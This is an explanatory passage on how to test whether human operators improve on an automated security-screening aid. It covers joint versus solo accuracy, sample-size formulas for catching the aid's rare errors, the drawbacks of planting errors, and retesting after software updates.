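A team can test whether the operator's final decision helps by measuring how well the operator performs alone, how well the aid performs alone, and how well they perform together. Comparing the joint result with the operator's shows whether the aid helps her, and comparing it with the aid's shows whether she improves on the aid. Each operator should judge different but equally difficult scenes with and without the aid, because she may remember scenes she has already judged. The test should use the people who will do the job, and any alternative design, such as a second person who breaks ties, should be tested on the same scenes.

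The test should also use the real time limit and the real consequence of missing it. If the door stays unlocked until the operator acts, a late answer counts as "clear", even if she was about to press "threat".

Testers should score right and wrong recommendations separately. Because the aid is usually right, an operator who copied it every time would score 93% overall and catch none of its errors. The catch rate alone is just as misleading. The ideal operator in the table catches only 37.5% of the aid's errors, while the less accurate one catches 63%. The ideal operator is still more accurate overall because they reject fewer correct recommendations.

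Wrong recommendations are scarce, so they determine how long the test must be. To estimate a proportion p within a given margin, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

independent observations. The requirement is largest when p is 0.5. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 96 errors. An aid that is right 93% of the time makes 7 errors in 100 scenes, so the test needs 96 / 0.07, or about 1,370 scenes. Halving the margin to 5 points would quadruple that to about 5,500.

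The aid's two kinds of error can require very different numbers of scenes. The table uses the same margin and allows five seconds per scene.

| Operator's rate of catching | Scenes with a threat | Scenes needed | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong recommendations | Any share | 1,370 | 1.9 hours |
| False alerts | 1 in 100 | 1,390 | 1.9 hours |
| Threats the aid missed | 1 in 2 | 2,740 | 3.8 hours |
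| Threats the aid missed | 1 in 100 | 137,000 | 190 hours |

Security teams most need the measurement in the last row, but it is also the hardest to obtain. Adding threats to the test makes it easier to obtain but changes the operators' task. Far more of the aid's alerts would then be right, so operators would learn to trust alerts that they should doubt at work. One compromise is to run long sessions with realistic numbers of threats to measure false alarms and workload, and a separate session with many threats to measure misses. The separate session would probably underestimate misses, because people search more carefully when threats are common.

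Planting extra errors has a similar drawback. If testers alter the recommendations so that the aid is wrong 30% of the time, they can collect 96 errors in 320 scenes. But an operator who notices will sensibly follow the aid less. With a 70% accurate aid, the ideal shift is about a third as large as with the 93% one, and the ideal operator would catch 72% of the errors instead of 37.5%. Her catch rate in the test would then be nearly twice what it will be with the real aid. Planted errors can also be too easy, since a false label on a well-lit, empty yard is easier to spot than the aid's own mistakes about people in dark coats.

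It is better to spread the scenes over many operators without changing the error rate. Twenty operators could each judge about 70 scenes and encounter about five errors. If testers must plant errors, they could put a few at the end of a long session, since people can be slow to notice that an aid has become less accurate.

Even 96 errors may be too few, because the formula assumes independent observations and some operators follow advice much more readily than others. If ten operators each see ten errors, and the correlation between one person's responses to different errors is 0.1, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 180 errors and 2,600 scenes. If everyone sees the same few errors, the result may also depend on whether those scenes were easy.

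Testers can find out whether the operator improves on the aid by counting how often she is right when she overrules it. The ideal operator is right in 72% of those cases. To have an 80% chance of showing that this rate is better than half, testers would need about 36 scenes in which she overrules the aid, which means running roughly 1,050 scenes in total. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, they should weight each by the harm it does.

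A passing result applies only to the version of the aid that the team tested. The US directive requires the armed services to watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests, and a warehouse would be wise to do the same after each software update. Rerunning 300 recorded scenes would take 25 minutes, but the scenes would include only about 21 of the aid's errors. The estimated catch rate could therefore be off by about 21 percentage points in either direction, and the team could easily miss a moderate decline.
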